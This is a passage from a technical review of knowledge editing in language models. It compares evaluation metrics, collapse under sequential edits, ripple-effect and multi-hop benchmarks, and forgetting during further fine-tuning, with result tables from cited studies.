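Liu and colleagues tested what this score measures by asking the unedited model 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions. Another language model judged that 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Accuracy with supplied tokens was 40.6% on the questions it answered correctly and 37.6% on the others. The score hardly distinguishes facts the model knows from facts it doesn't, because later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model can predict "Institute of Technology" with little knowledge of the subject.

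Exact matching did no better, since the model's correct answers matched the listed wording only 0.5% of the time. This mismatch may also explain part of the improvement after editing, because 2,000 edits with short answers could make the model more likely to give short answers. Cai and colleagues point out that locality on zsRE counts newly correct answers as well as preserved ones. They found that newly correct answers contributed to the high locality scores of the methods they compared with EngramEdit.

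Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its former self instead of with a list of answers. One of their measures takes the $k$ most likely next tokens after a question $x$, before the edit ($T_k$) and after it ($T'_k$), and computes their overlap:

$$\text{overlap}_k(x) = \frac{|T_k(x)\cap T'_k(x)|}{k}$$

To compare the measures, they varied the strength of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing existing keys by a factor of 10,000. The overlap figures below use $k = 1$, so they give the share of questions for which the most likely next token stayed the same.

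| MEMIT's penalty | CounterFact, usual locality | CounterFact, overlap | zsRE, usual locality | zsRE, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| Strongest | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| Standard | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Weakest | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual locality scores barely change with the penalty, and on zsRE they are higher with weak protection than with strong, while overlap falls steadily. The order of the ten editing methods by overlap was also much the same on both datasets, whereas their order by the usual locality scores on one dataset had almost no relation to their order on the other.

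But a low overlap doesn't prove that the model has lost facts. If it used to begin an answer with "The actor was" and now begins with the actor's name, the most likely token has changed even though the model still gives the same fact. Liu and colleagues' comparison also favours measures of change, since they judged the measures by how well they followed a penalty on change. Overlap is good for detecting that an edit had wide effects, but to find out whether those effects include lost knowledge, researchers still have to check facts that the model answered correctly before the edit.

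Neither dataset normally includes a check on other facts about the edited subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows*, give the example of the footballer Marco Reus. When ROME changed his stored citizenship from Germany to Britain, the model also began to give British answers to questions about his wife and other parts of his life.

Editing one fact about a subject with ROME is likely to affect other facts about that subject, because ROME computes the key at the last token of the subject's name. In a sentence about Marco Reus, the model processes that token before the words that show whether the sentence is about his citizenship, club or wife. The new value can therefore affect the answer to any question that contains his name.

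The researchers added a test of the subject's other relations to CounterFact and designed a method that edits at the last token of the relation, where the model has processed both the name and the question. The method scored over 30% better on the new test than leading ROME-type methods. But editing at this position has the opposite weakness. Prompts about different people's citizenship produce similar hidden states there, so the researchers had to add a constraint to stop the edit from spreading to other subjects.

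A table with complete rows provides this check without extra work. After an edit changes Anya's birth city to Madison, the model should still output MIT as her university and Meta as her employer. With real subjects, researchers must first decide which facts should stay the same, because some should change with the edit. The RippleEdits and MQuAKE datasets test for these related changes.

### Collapse that the scores conceal

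*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a single ROME edit could also damage a model's general command of language. It measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Locality | Perplexity | Accuracy on a two-choice reasoning test |
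|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the software Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

After the first edit, which passed its locality test, the model could hardly predict ordinary text and did little better than chance on the reasoning test. The second edit did far less damage, though it failed its locality test. Such collapses were rare among single edits, and none occurred when the researchers edited GPT-J with zsRE facts. In their 2025 experiments, they used a revised version of ROME because the original computed its keys inconsistently.

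Collapse is much more common when edits accumulate. *The Mirage of Model Editing* applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. Under realistic scoring, ROME and MEMIT then succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edits in any of the three models. Locality averaged about 21% across all methods, but hardly any method scored near that average. GRACE scored 100% because it left unrelated answers alone, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded. ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored between 0% and 3% on locality.

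Testing edits only immediately after they are made would miss any later deterioration. When the researchers made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches, the first batch initially worked well but got worse with each later batch.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, ran the full datasets as streams of single edits, 20,877 from CounterFact and 19,086 from zsRE. These are some of the results for Llama 3:

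| Method | CounterFact, success | CounterFact, locality | zsRE, success | zsRE, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.18 | 89.79 | 36.11 | 32.09 |
| MEMIT | 50.95 | 49.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| PRUNE | 49.88 | 50.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.27 | 49.98 | 22.30 | 1.57 |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling | 97.95 | 60.44 | 93.17 | 32.15 |

MEMIT seems to have made half of its edits work on CounterFact, but on zsRE it left a model that answered almost nothing correctly, probably because the two datasets have different scoring rules. Suppose a model is so damaged that it gives the same probabilities whatever the prompt. If it ranks Paris above Seattle, it passes the success test for an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, but fails the locality test for every other Seattle landmark. If it ranks Seattle higher, the results are reversed. Across many records, its success and locality scores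 must therefore add up to 100%. MEMIT's two scores add up to exactly 100%, and PRUNE's to 100.01%.

An average of the scores can make a collapsed model look better than an unedited one. On CounterFact, MEMIT raised generalisation from 9.39% to 50.95%, so the mean of success, generalisation and locality rose from 35.5% to 50.3% although the model had collapsed. Cai and colleagues use this mean as an overall score for editing methods. It works for a functioning model, but researchers need strict success or a test of general ability to check that the model still functions.

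Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace the collapse to a feedback loop. Each edit tends to enlarge the weight matrix, and a larger matrix makes the method compute larger values for the next edit, which enlarge the matrix further. Norm-Anchor Scaling, their remedy, rescales each new value to a fixed length typical of the original model. It prevented collapse, but locality on CounterFact still fell by 29 points.

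In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look instead at what each edit protects. When MEMIT makes edits one at a time, each edit protects the model's original facts but not those from earlier edits. AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits and lasts longer. Yet on Llama 3 and CounterFact, both methods deteriorated sharply after about 2,000 sequential edits, while MEMIT still worked when it made 10,000 edits together. The number of edits alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse. This is consistent with MEMIT's original result with 10,000 zsRE facts.

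The researchers derived an update that, after each new edit, gives the same weights as making all the edits so far in a single batch. The proof assumes that the keys and the required changes in value stay fixed, which isn't fully true when edits to one layer affect the next. After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, strict success was still 91.3% on CounterFact and 90.9% on zsRE. Accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment stayed above 80%.

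Generalisation on CounterFact was only 49.0%. The researchers counted an answer only if the model ranked it above every alternative, so a collapsed model would score near zero rather than 50%.

### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT change middle layers because causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores hidden states, found large effects there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layer where tracing finds the fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete correctly.

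For each fact, they traced the effect of the feed-forward networks in different layers. They then used ROME to edit the fact in each of nine layers in turn. They measured the result by how much of the possible increase in the new attribute's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p'(a^*\mid d) - p(a^*\mid d)}{1 - p(a^*\mid d)}$$

Edits to layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

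Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seemed closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained the most variation when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, as in causal tracing itself, but even then it explained only about 3% more than the choice of layer did.

One reason for the weak relationship may be that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship with scores for rewordings and similar subjects, with other editing methods and with GPT-2 XL, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

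The evidence for editing by location comes from averages over many facts. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, it worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. In their tracing experiments, single hidden states had the largest average effect at layer 15, also at the last token of the subject. They had suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, causal tracing could identify a suitable region of the model without predicting the best layer for each fact.

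Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they argue that an editor need not find the layer that supplied "Seattle" to make the model answer "Paris", because an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others. Anyone choosing a layer can test a sample of edits in several layers and compare the results, without tracing each fact first.

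## Testing whether the consequences of an edit follow

Suppose a researcher changes Anya Briar Forger's employer from Meta Platforms to United Airlines, which has its headquarters in Chicago. In bioS the employer determines the work city, so hers should change from Menlo Park to Chicago. Her birth date, birth city, university and major should stay the same, because the program drew them independently of the employer.

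The work city is a downstream fact, meaning one that should change because another fact has changed. This consequence is certain, but others are only probable. SynWikiBio loosely matches majors to employers, so changing a person's employer to a company in another industry should make some majors more likely without determining which one is right. Researchers have to test probable consequences like this by comparing probabilities instead of checking for a single correct answer.

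Even when an edit logically guarantees a second change, the model may not make that change. If the model gets Menlo Park from Meta, editing Anya's employer might also change the city. Allen-Zhu and Li's models seemed to get the city from the employer in this way after training on biographies in a fixed order. But if the model connects Menlo Park directly with Anya's name, there is no reason to expect an edit to the employer to change the city.

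### Questions from neighbouring rows

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called RippleEdits, using the links between Wikidata facts to work out what each edit should affect. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and they check the result with six kinds of question.

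| Kind of question | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling | Prince |
| Compositionality I | professions of Prince's siblings | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Carminowe |
| Preservation | a sibling of Prince other than Carminowe | Tyka Nelson |
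| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | the same as before |

The researchers chose 54 relations. For each, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for finding the new value. A program applies these rules to the rows around the edited fact and puts the results into templates to produce about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Any relation of the subject that isn't on the list should keep its value.

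They scored a question only if the edit had worked and the model had already stored the other facts needed for the answer. A model that hasn't stored Carminowe's profession can't output it as the profession of one of Prince's siblings, however well the edit worked.

In these 2023 experiments, ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged between 38% and 66% correct on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They answered at least 86.8% of questions that used another name for the subject correctly in every setting. Logical consequences were much harder, especially for well-known subjects. ROME on GPT-J got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

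Leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked better. With LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The models could draw many of these conclusions from a fact in the prompt, but not from the same fact edited into the weights. Cohen and colleagues also examined samples of 200 failed answers. After ROME edits, the model kept the old answer in only about a fifth to a quarter of them. In the others it gave a different wrong answer or declined to answer.

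The averages overstate how well editing worked, because many answers appear in the edit itself. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports that this was true of 1,373 of the 2,959 questions in its test set about facts that an edit should affect. A model could pass the questions about Paisley Park Records and Prince Roger Nelson by producing "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever the input relates to Prince.

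Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods with RippleEdits on GPT-J:

| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay but went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
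| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit correctly updated more of the facts that follow from an edit than ROME did, but it also damaged more of the facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures but still damaged over half of the facts it should have left alone. Huang and colleagues found more damage where the facts to be preserved had similar internal representations, though they describe this as a correlation. They propose planning the changes to related facts together and refusing edits that look too risky.

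### Questions that need a chain of facts

MQuAKE, the dataset of Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrates on questions that combine two, three or four facts. One of them is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Two edits change the route to the answer:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
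| Employer of that person | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Headquarters of that employer | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

Nobody edits James Watt's employer. The model has to combine a fact it already knew with two new ones.

Zhong and colleagues drew the chains from 37 Wikidata relations and kept only those for which GPT-J could recall each unedited fact on its own. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of each question, and a correct answer to any one of them counted as a success. A second part of the dataset uses facts that changed between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister.

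In the original experiments, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the facts that MEMIT had edited. In 91.3% of cases it recalled every separate fact in the chain, but it answered only 7.0% of the chain questions. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly with the old facts, so a general inability to combine facts does not explain most of the drop. Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised the score after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues proposed keeping the edits in an external list, which the model checks at each step of its answer.

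The 3,000 questions used in these experiments were corrected in 2024 because some of the edits conflicted. If one question depends on WALL-E's creator being changed to James Watt and another depends on the creator still being Andrew Stanton, a model that receives all the edits at once can't answer both as expected.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on a later version of the dataset. The table gives the percentage of chain questions answered correctly.

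| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, two facts | Llama 3.1 8B, four facts | Qwen 2.5 7B, two facts | Qwen 2.5 7B, four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 3.5 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 5.0 | 31.3 | 13.5 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| CaKE | 69.3 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| CODE with extra training examples | 79.3 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 83.5 |

Li and colleagues' own method, CODE, trains the model to reason from a story about why the fact changed. CaKE trains it on examples that use the edited fact in longer chains. Both do far better than MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which write the bare fact into the weights. But after 90 real-world edits with CaKE, Qwen's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 72.0% to 39.4%. With CODE it was 71.7%.

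Some consequences require a comparison or a count instead of a chain. For example, *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changed the stated location of Pidgeon Island from Antarctica to Asia, then asked whether it was on the same continent as China. The study measured how often a model switched from the old answer to the new one. A model with 13 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning switched in 44.7% of cases when the new facts were in the prompt, 11.5% after fine-tuning and 5.5% after MEMIT edits. The 5,010 questions depend on about five changed facts each, so one failed edit can spoil an answer. But the edited models also often failed to bring up facts they could state when asked directly, and MEMIT made their reasoning incoherent.

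### A world with known probabilities

RippleEdits and MQuAKE cover consequences that their rules treat as certain. To test probable ones, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built a small world in which they could calculate how likely each fact should be after an edit. Their training text contains 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects, based on Wikidata and written in a simple formal language. They linked its ten relations in pairs:

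| Relation | Relation that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Educated at | occupation |
| Place of birth | citizenship |
| Position | sports team |
| Sport | time zone |
| Instance of | country |

About 20% of the facts depend on another fact about the same subject, and the model has to memorise the rest. The text states each fact ten times, with a deliberately wrong attribute in up to four of those sentences. It also includes sentences that call a fact true or false, or combine facts with "and", "or" and "not". The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts.

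A separate Bayesian model supplies the right probabilities. It counts the sentences about a subject and starts every possible attribute with one extra count, so that nothing is impossible. If $n_u$ of $N$ sentences say that a person attended university $u$, and there are $K$ universities, then

$$p(u\mid s)=\frac{1+n_u}{K+N}$$

To get the probability of an occupation $d$, it averages over the universities the person may have attended:

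$$p(d\mid s)=\sum_u p(d\mid u)\,p(u\mid s)$$

The term $p(d\mid u)$ comes from the occupations of everyone in the text who may have attended $u$. An edit adds $w$ observations of the new attribute $u^*$:

$$p'(u^*\mid s)=\frac{1+n_{u^*}+w}{K+N+w}$$

Hase and colleagues chose the smallest $w$ that makes the new attribute at least 95% probable.

For example, such a world might have only three universities, MIT, Juilliard and Yale, and two occupations, engineer and musician. Anya attended MIT according to eight sentences and Juilliard according to two. Among former students, 80% of MIT's, 10% of Juilliard's and 50% of Yale's are engineers, and the rest are musicians. An edit to make Anya a Juilliard graduate then needs a weight of 187 to give Juilliard a probability of 0.95, since $(1+2+187)/(3+10+187)=0.95$.

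| | MIT | Juilliard | Yale | Engineer | Musician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 69% | 23% | 8% | 62% | 38% |
| After the edit | 4.5% | 95% | 0.5% | 13% | 87% |

The edit mentions only her university, but her most likely occupation changes from engineer to musician. She still might not be a musician, so a model that gave "musician" a probability of 100% would also be wrong, though less wrong than one that kept "engineer".

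Hase and colleagues edited their language model with a small fine-tuning update, similar in form to ROME's. The results cover edits that should have changed the downstream answer. The error is the average gap between the language model's probability and the Bayesian one.

| Fact tested | Correct before | Correct after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
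| Downstream fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The model got only 1% of the downstream facts right, probably because it mostly kept the old answers. The edit would still be excellent by CounterFact's standards, since the new fact is in place and other subjects are almost unaffected. Downstream accuracy averaged over all edits fell only from 93% to 76%, because about half of the edits repeated what the training text had said and so required no new answer.

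The edited model was also inconsistent about the edited fact. It could complete a sentence with the new university but fail to classify the same sentence as true. But it already handled "not", "and" and "or" poorly before the edit, so that part of the inconsistency can't be due to editing.

The training text states each person's occupation directly ten times, but the Bayesian model that defines the right answer uses those sentences only to learn what former students of each university tend to do. If the text mostly called Anya an engineer, one could reasonably conclude that she is an engineer who went to Juilliard. The language model had memorised the occupations, and keeping them after the edit is a failure under the rules of this world, but it would not always be irrational.

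The experiment covers one small model and one editing method. Hase and colleagues point out that a larger model might do better, since theirs lacks even basic logical abilities. The 1% figure is therefore strong evidence about this set-up but only weakly indicates how large the problem is elsewhere. Given the results from RippleEdits and MQuAKE, the problem is probably general.

### Edits that distort what a model has learned

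An edit can also disturb facts that have no link to it in any table. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on the same subject from side effects on seemingly unrelated facts with similar hidden states. Tests built from neighbouring rows will often miss the second kind.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied such damage using 2,048 numbered entities arranged in a ring, in three different random orders. Each relation maps an entity to the entity one to four steps away in one direction, such as "two steps clockwise in the first ring". The facts constrain one another because two single steps must lead to the same entity as one double step.

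A two-layer model trained on walks around the rings recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, and could combine relations in ways it had not seen in training. A two-dimensional map of its hidden states showed the entities in a ring. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour and measured how far the layout changed:

$$R=\frac{\lVert D'-D\rVert_F}{\lVert D\rVert_F}$$

$D$ lists the distances between the hidden states of every pair of entities before the edit, and $D'$ lists them after it. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table shows the average effect of one edit on a ring that ROME was supposed to protect.

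| Steps between the true and the false neighbour | Change in accuracy | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 points | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | 27.28 |

Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2=0.905$).

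Nishi and colleagues argue that the edit damages recall by breaking up the layout, an effect they call representation shattering, but they don't claim to have proved it. A larger change to the weights could cause both the distortion and the errors. $R$ is also an imperfect measure of whether the ring has broken, because it rises if all the distances grow in proportion, which would leave the shape intact.

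They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states for the months of the year also form a ring. They made 36 false edits with MEMIT, such as changing which month comes eight months after January. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

Testing birth cities in bioS can't reveal this kind of damage, because each person's city is independent of everyone else's. A random table makes individual facts easy to test, but it gives the model no larger structure that an edit could break.

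### Training an editor to carry consequences through

Most editing methods try to make a model state the new fact and hope that the consequences follow. PropMEND makes the consequences part of the training. Like MEND, it uses a second network, the editor, to turn an ordinary training step into a better edit. The model first computes a gradient, the change to its weights $W$ that would make the text of the new fact $f$ more likely. The editor $g_\phi$ then modifies it:

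$$\tilde W = W + g_\phi\big(\nabla_W[-\log p_W(f)]\big)$$

MEND trains the editor so that the edited model can answer a reworded version of the same question. PropMEND instead uses $P$ questions $q_i$ about consequences, with answers $a_i$:

$$L_e=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i\mid q_i)$$

A second term penalises changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions. After this training, the editor receives only the new fact and must produce an edit that lets the model answer such questions.

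On the RippleEdits questions whose answers did not appear in the edit, PropMEND raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.2% to 22.4%, while the next best editing method reached 12.7%. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%, so some of the remaining errors probably came from the questions. Many of these are about obscure people and places, and Liu and colleagues, unlike Cohen and colleagues, did not remove questions that required facts the model had never learned.

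They therefore made a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from well-known entities and relations. Each text introduces an invented person or company and links it to three real entities. Adam Jacobson, for example, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One question asks for the currency of the country he was born in. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, could answer about 90% of the simple questions, such as "What is the currency of the United States?"

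All the test texts were new, and some involved entities or relations that were also absent from the editor's training. The larger editor in the table has 3.4 billion parameters and was trained on 30,000 texts, compared with 163 million parameters and 4,000 texts for the smaller one.

| Real entities and relations in the test | No edit | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
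| Both familiar to the editor | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The larger editor almost solved the familiar cases but made no real difference when both entities and relations were new. It seems to have learned particular kinds of inference, such as from a country to its currency, more than a general way to connect new facts with old ones. With the fact in the prompt, the same model stayed above 50% throughout.

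When Liu and colleagues trained a version of PropMEND on rewordings of edits instead of on their consequences, its score on the familiar cases fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. They tested only one edit at a time and only short answers, and even the smaller editor needs a lot of memory. The dataset also avoids a difficulty of the employer edit, because Adam Jacobson is invented and the model has no stored birthplace for him that the edit must replace.

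### Who decides what should follow

Changing Anya's employer has a clear consequence, but changing her work city to New York does not, because the same edit request could reflect two different events. She might have moved to one of the roughly 36 companies with headquarters there, in which case her employer should also change, but nothing indicates which one it should be. Or Meta might have moved there, in which case she still works for Meta and about 380 colleagues also need a new work city.

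Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else? If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere. Nishi and colleagues give an example from basketball. If Reggie Miller had been the most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan, would Jordan's team still have reached the finals that year, or would Miller have played for it?

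The people who write the test decide which facts an edit should change, and their decisions can conflict. When an edit makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, Cohen and colleagues list Prince's mother among the facts that should stay the same. But one of their rules says that siblings have the same mother, so Carminowe's mother would become Prince's. Either could be right, depending on whether the two are full siblings. A model's answer might therefore be marked wrong only because it fits the other reading.

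Probable consequences are even harder to label. Hase and colleagues ask how likely a newly discovered species should be to be venomous once it turns out to be a vertebrate. Experts may disagree, and if their estimates fall into two distinct groups, the average represents neither. An invented world avoids this disagreement because its builders choose the dependencies. For example, Hase and colleagues built a world in which a subject's sport affects its time zone.

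They also doubt that every inconsistency is a failure. A language model learns from many authors who contradict one another, and it may imitate them instead of holding one set of beliefs. Developers who treat it as a database would then have to keep the facts consistent themselves. But someone who asks who is married to the prime minister needs an up-to-date answer either way, so these doubts affect how we explain a failure more than whether it matters.

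An edit request also lacks the context that people use to interpret a surprising claim, such as who is making it and what happened. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters and found that edited models often stated a new fact and then contradicted it, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then saying it is in Paris. When they forced an unedited Qwen model to begin its answer with the false fact, it contradicted that fact in up to 95.6% of cases. When the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as an agreement to dismantle the tower and rebuild it in Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%.

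Li and colleagues conclude that inserting isolated facts is flawed in principle. The forced answers are weak evidence for this, because a model that still has the old fact in its weights is right to correct a falsehood. Their result does show that a model is much more likely to accept a change when given a reason for it. The story behind the change also determines some of its consequences. If the tower was moved to Rome, it still opened in Paris in 1889, but it would need a different history if it had always stood in Rome.

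When an edit reflects a real change in the world, researchers can look up its consequences in a later copy of Wikidata. After Rishi Sunak became British prime minister, for example, a later copy could show who was now married to the prime minister. But Zhong and colleagues found that most differences between their two copies were changes in how Wikidata classified things, so they had to select six relations by hand, mostly about who holds which position. A model trained after April 2023 may already have learned these updates, so testing newer models this way requires newer changes.

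## Adding new people and removing stored facts

An edit request targets one fact at a time. Developers more often update a model by training it further on new text, and relation tables can test this too. A researcher leaves some people out of the first round of training, then trains the model on them in a second round. Old and new people have the same relations, and their attributes come from the same lists, so their scores are comparable. The researcher can use these scores to measure how much the model has learned about the new people and how much it has lost about the old ones.

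### Confident answers about strangers

The people left out can be used to check for overconfidence even before the second round. In a random table, if the model's loss on them is above the no-knowledge baseline, the model is confident without reason.

With 200 equally likely cities, the baseline is 5.30 nats. Suppose a model gives one city a probability of 90% for a person it has never encountered, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199. It will be right once in 200 times, and its average loss is

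$$\tfrac{1}{200}\big(-\ln 0.9\big) + \tfrac{199}{200}\Big(-\ln\tfrac{0.1}{199}\Big) \approx 7.56 \text{ nats.}$$

Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on 16,000 people missing from its training text. The model was overconfident, but less confident about them than about people it had learned about. On average, its top choice had a lower probability, and the rest of the probability was more spread out. Developers might use this difference to detect some made-up answers, but a difference between averages doesn't mean they could reliably classify any single answer.

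### What further training does to old facts

Zucchet and colleagues then took a model trained on 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on new ones. Recall of the old people collapsed within about a hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse. The model did learn the new facts with longer fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the slow start to the model's confident but wrong predictions about the new people, which training has to correct first, while the model loses old facts.

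The model still answered correctly for some of the old people, even though its loss on them rose close to the no-knowledge baseline. Confident mistakes about the others can raise the average loss that far, so loss alone overstates the forgetting.

Fine-tuning on people the model had already partly learned did not cause the same rapid collapse. The model had been trained on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. Its accuracy on the other 120,000 was about 50%, and fine-tuning on them raised it to almost 70%. Resuming training is therefore not enough to cause the damage, which seems to depend on the people being new.

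The researchers conclude that adding new people damages stored facts mainly in the feed-forward networks, where new associations overwrite old ones. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that new names disrupt attention and stop the model from reaching facts it still stores. The researchers also trained a tiny network without attention to link 8,192 random vectors, standing in for names, to 30 possible values. Adding new pairs damaged the old ones in much the same way. This shows that overwriting can happen without attention, but not that it is the only cause of the damage in a language model.

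One remedy is replay, mixing some of the old biographies into the new training text. With 4,000 new people, replay reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the model recover facts, but it did not prevent the initial drop. Even with replay, a developer who stops training early to save money could therefore end up with a model that has lost old facts and gained few new ones.

When Zucchet and colleagues divided the 64,000 people into groups and trained on one group after another, the model learned later groups more easily but also forgot earlier ones faster. This could reverse at the very end of training, when each step changes the weights only slightly. With eight groups, the model recalled the second-to-last group better than the last.

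### Forgetting inside the model

Ou and colleagues looked for signs of forgetting in the model's circuits, the connections that matter most for recall. They took the GPT-2 Small model that had learned their invented biographies and trained it for ten passes on a new set made the same way. During this training, they compared its circuits with those from the end of the first round. For two sets of connections $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard similarity:

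$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They report that the circuits changed more than 60% of their connections. If this means the similarity fell below 0.4, the change is smaller than the percentage suggests, because two circuits of 8,000 connections each with a similarity of 0.4 share about 4,600 connections.

Ou and colleagues also tried replay, regularly replacing a fixed share of the new text with original biographies. They conclude that this reduced forgetting by reactivating parts of the old circuits. But they infer this from the similarity of the circuits, not from recall scores. A model could recall an employer through different connections, or get it wrong using the same ones. The recall scores of Zucchet and colleagues are better evidence for replay, and they show only a partial benefit.

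The large change in circuits could be consistent with the stable attention patterns in the other experiment, because a model can attend to the same words while the information passing along its connections changes. Differences between the experiments could also help explain the results. For example, GPT-2 Small had already learned from web text, while the other model had trained only on biographies.

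### Two biographies for one person

New text can also contradict what a model has already learned. Davidson and colleagues found that a model trained on a replacement fact may confirm both the old and the new answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* examines what happens inside a model that has learned two versions of a fact.

Its table has 1,000 people with two conflicting biographies each and 1,000 with only one. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. For some people, the employer differs instead. The researchers trained four models on both biographies together, so the experiment tests a contradiction within one body of text rather than a later update. The models gave the answer from the second biography for about half of the 1,000 people who had two.

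To find where the conflict appears, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step of turning a hidden state into next-token probabilities to earlier layers. They compared each model with a copy trained without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the entropy of the predictions kept falling towards zero in the version trained without contradictions but rose towards one in the other. If entropy was measured in bits, a value of one means an even choice between two answers. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

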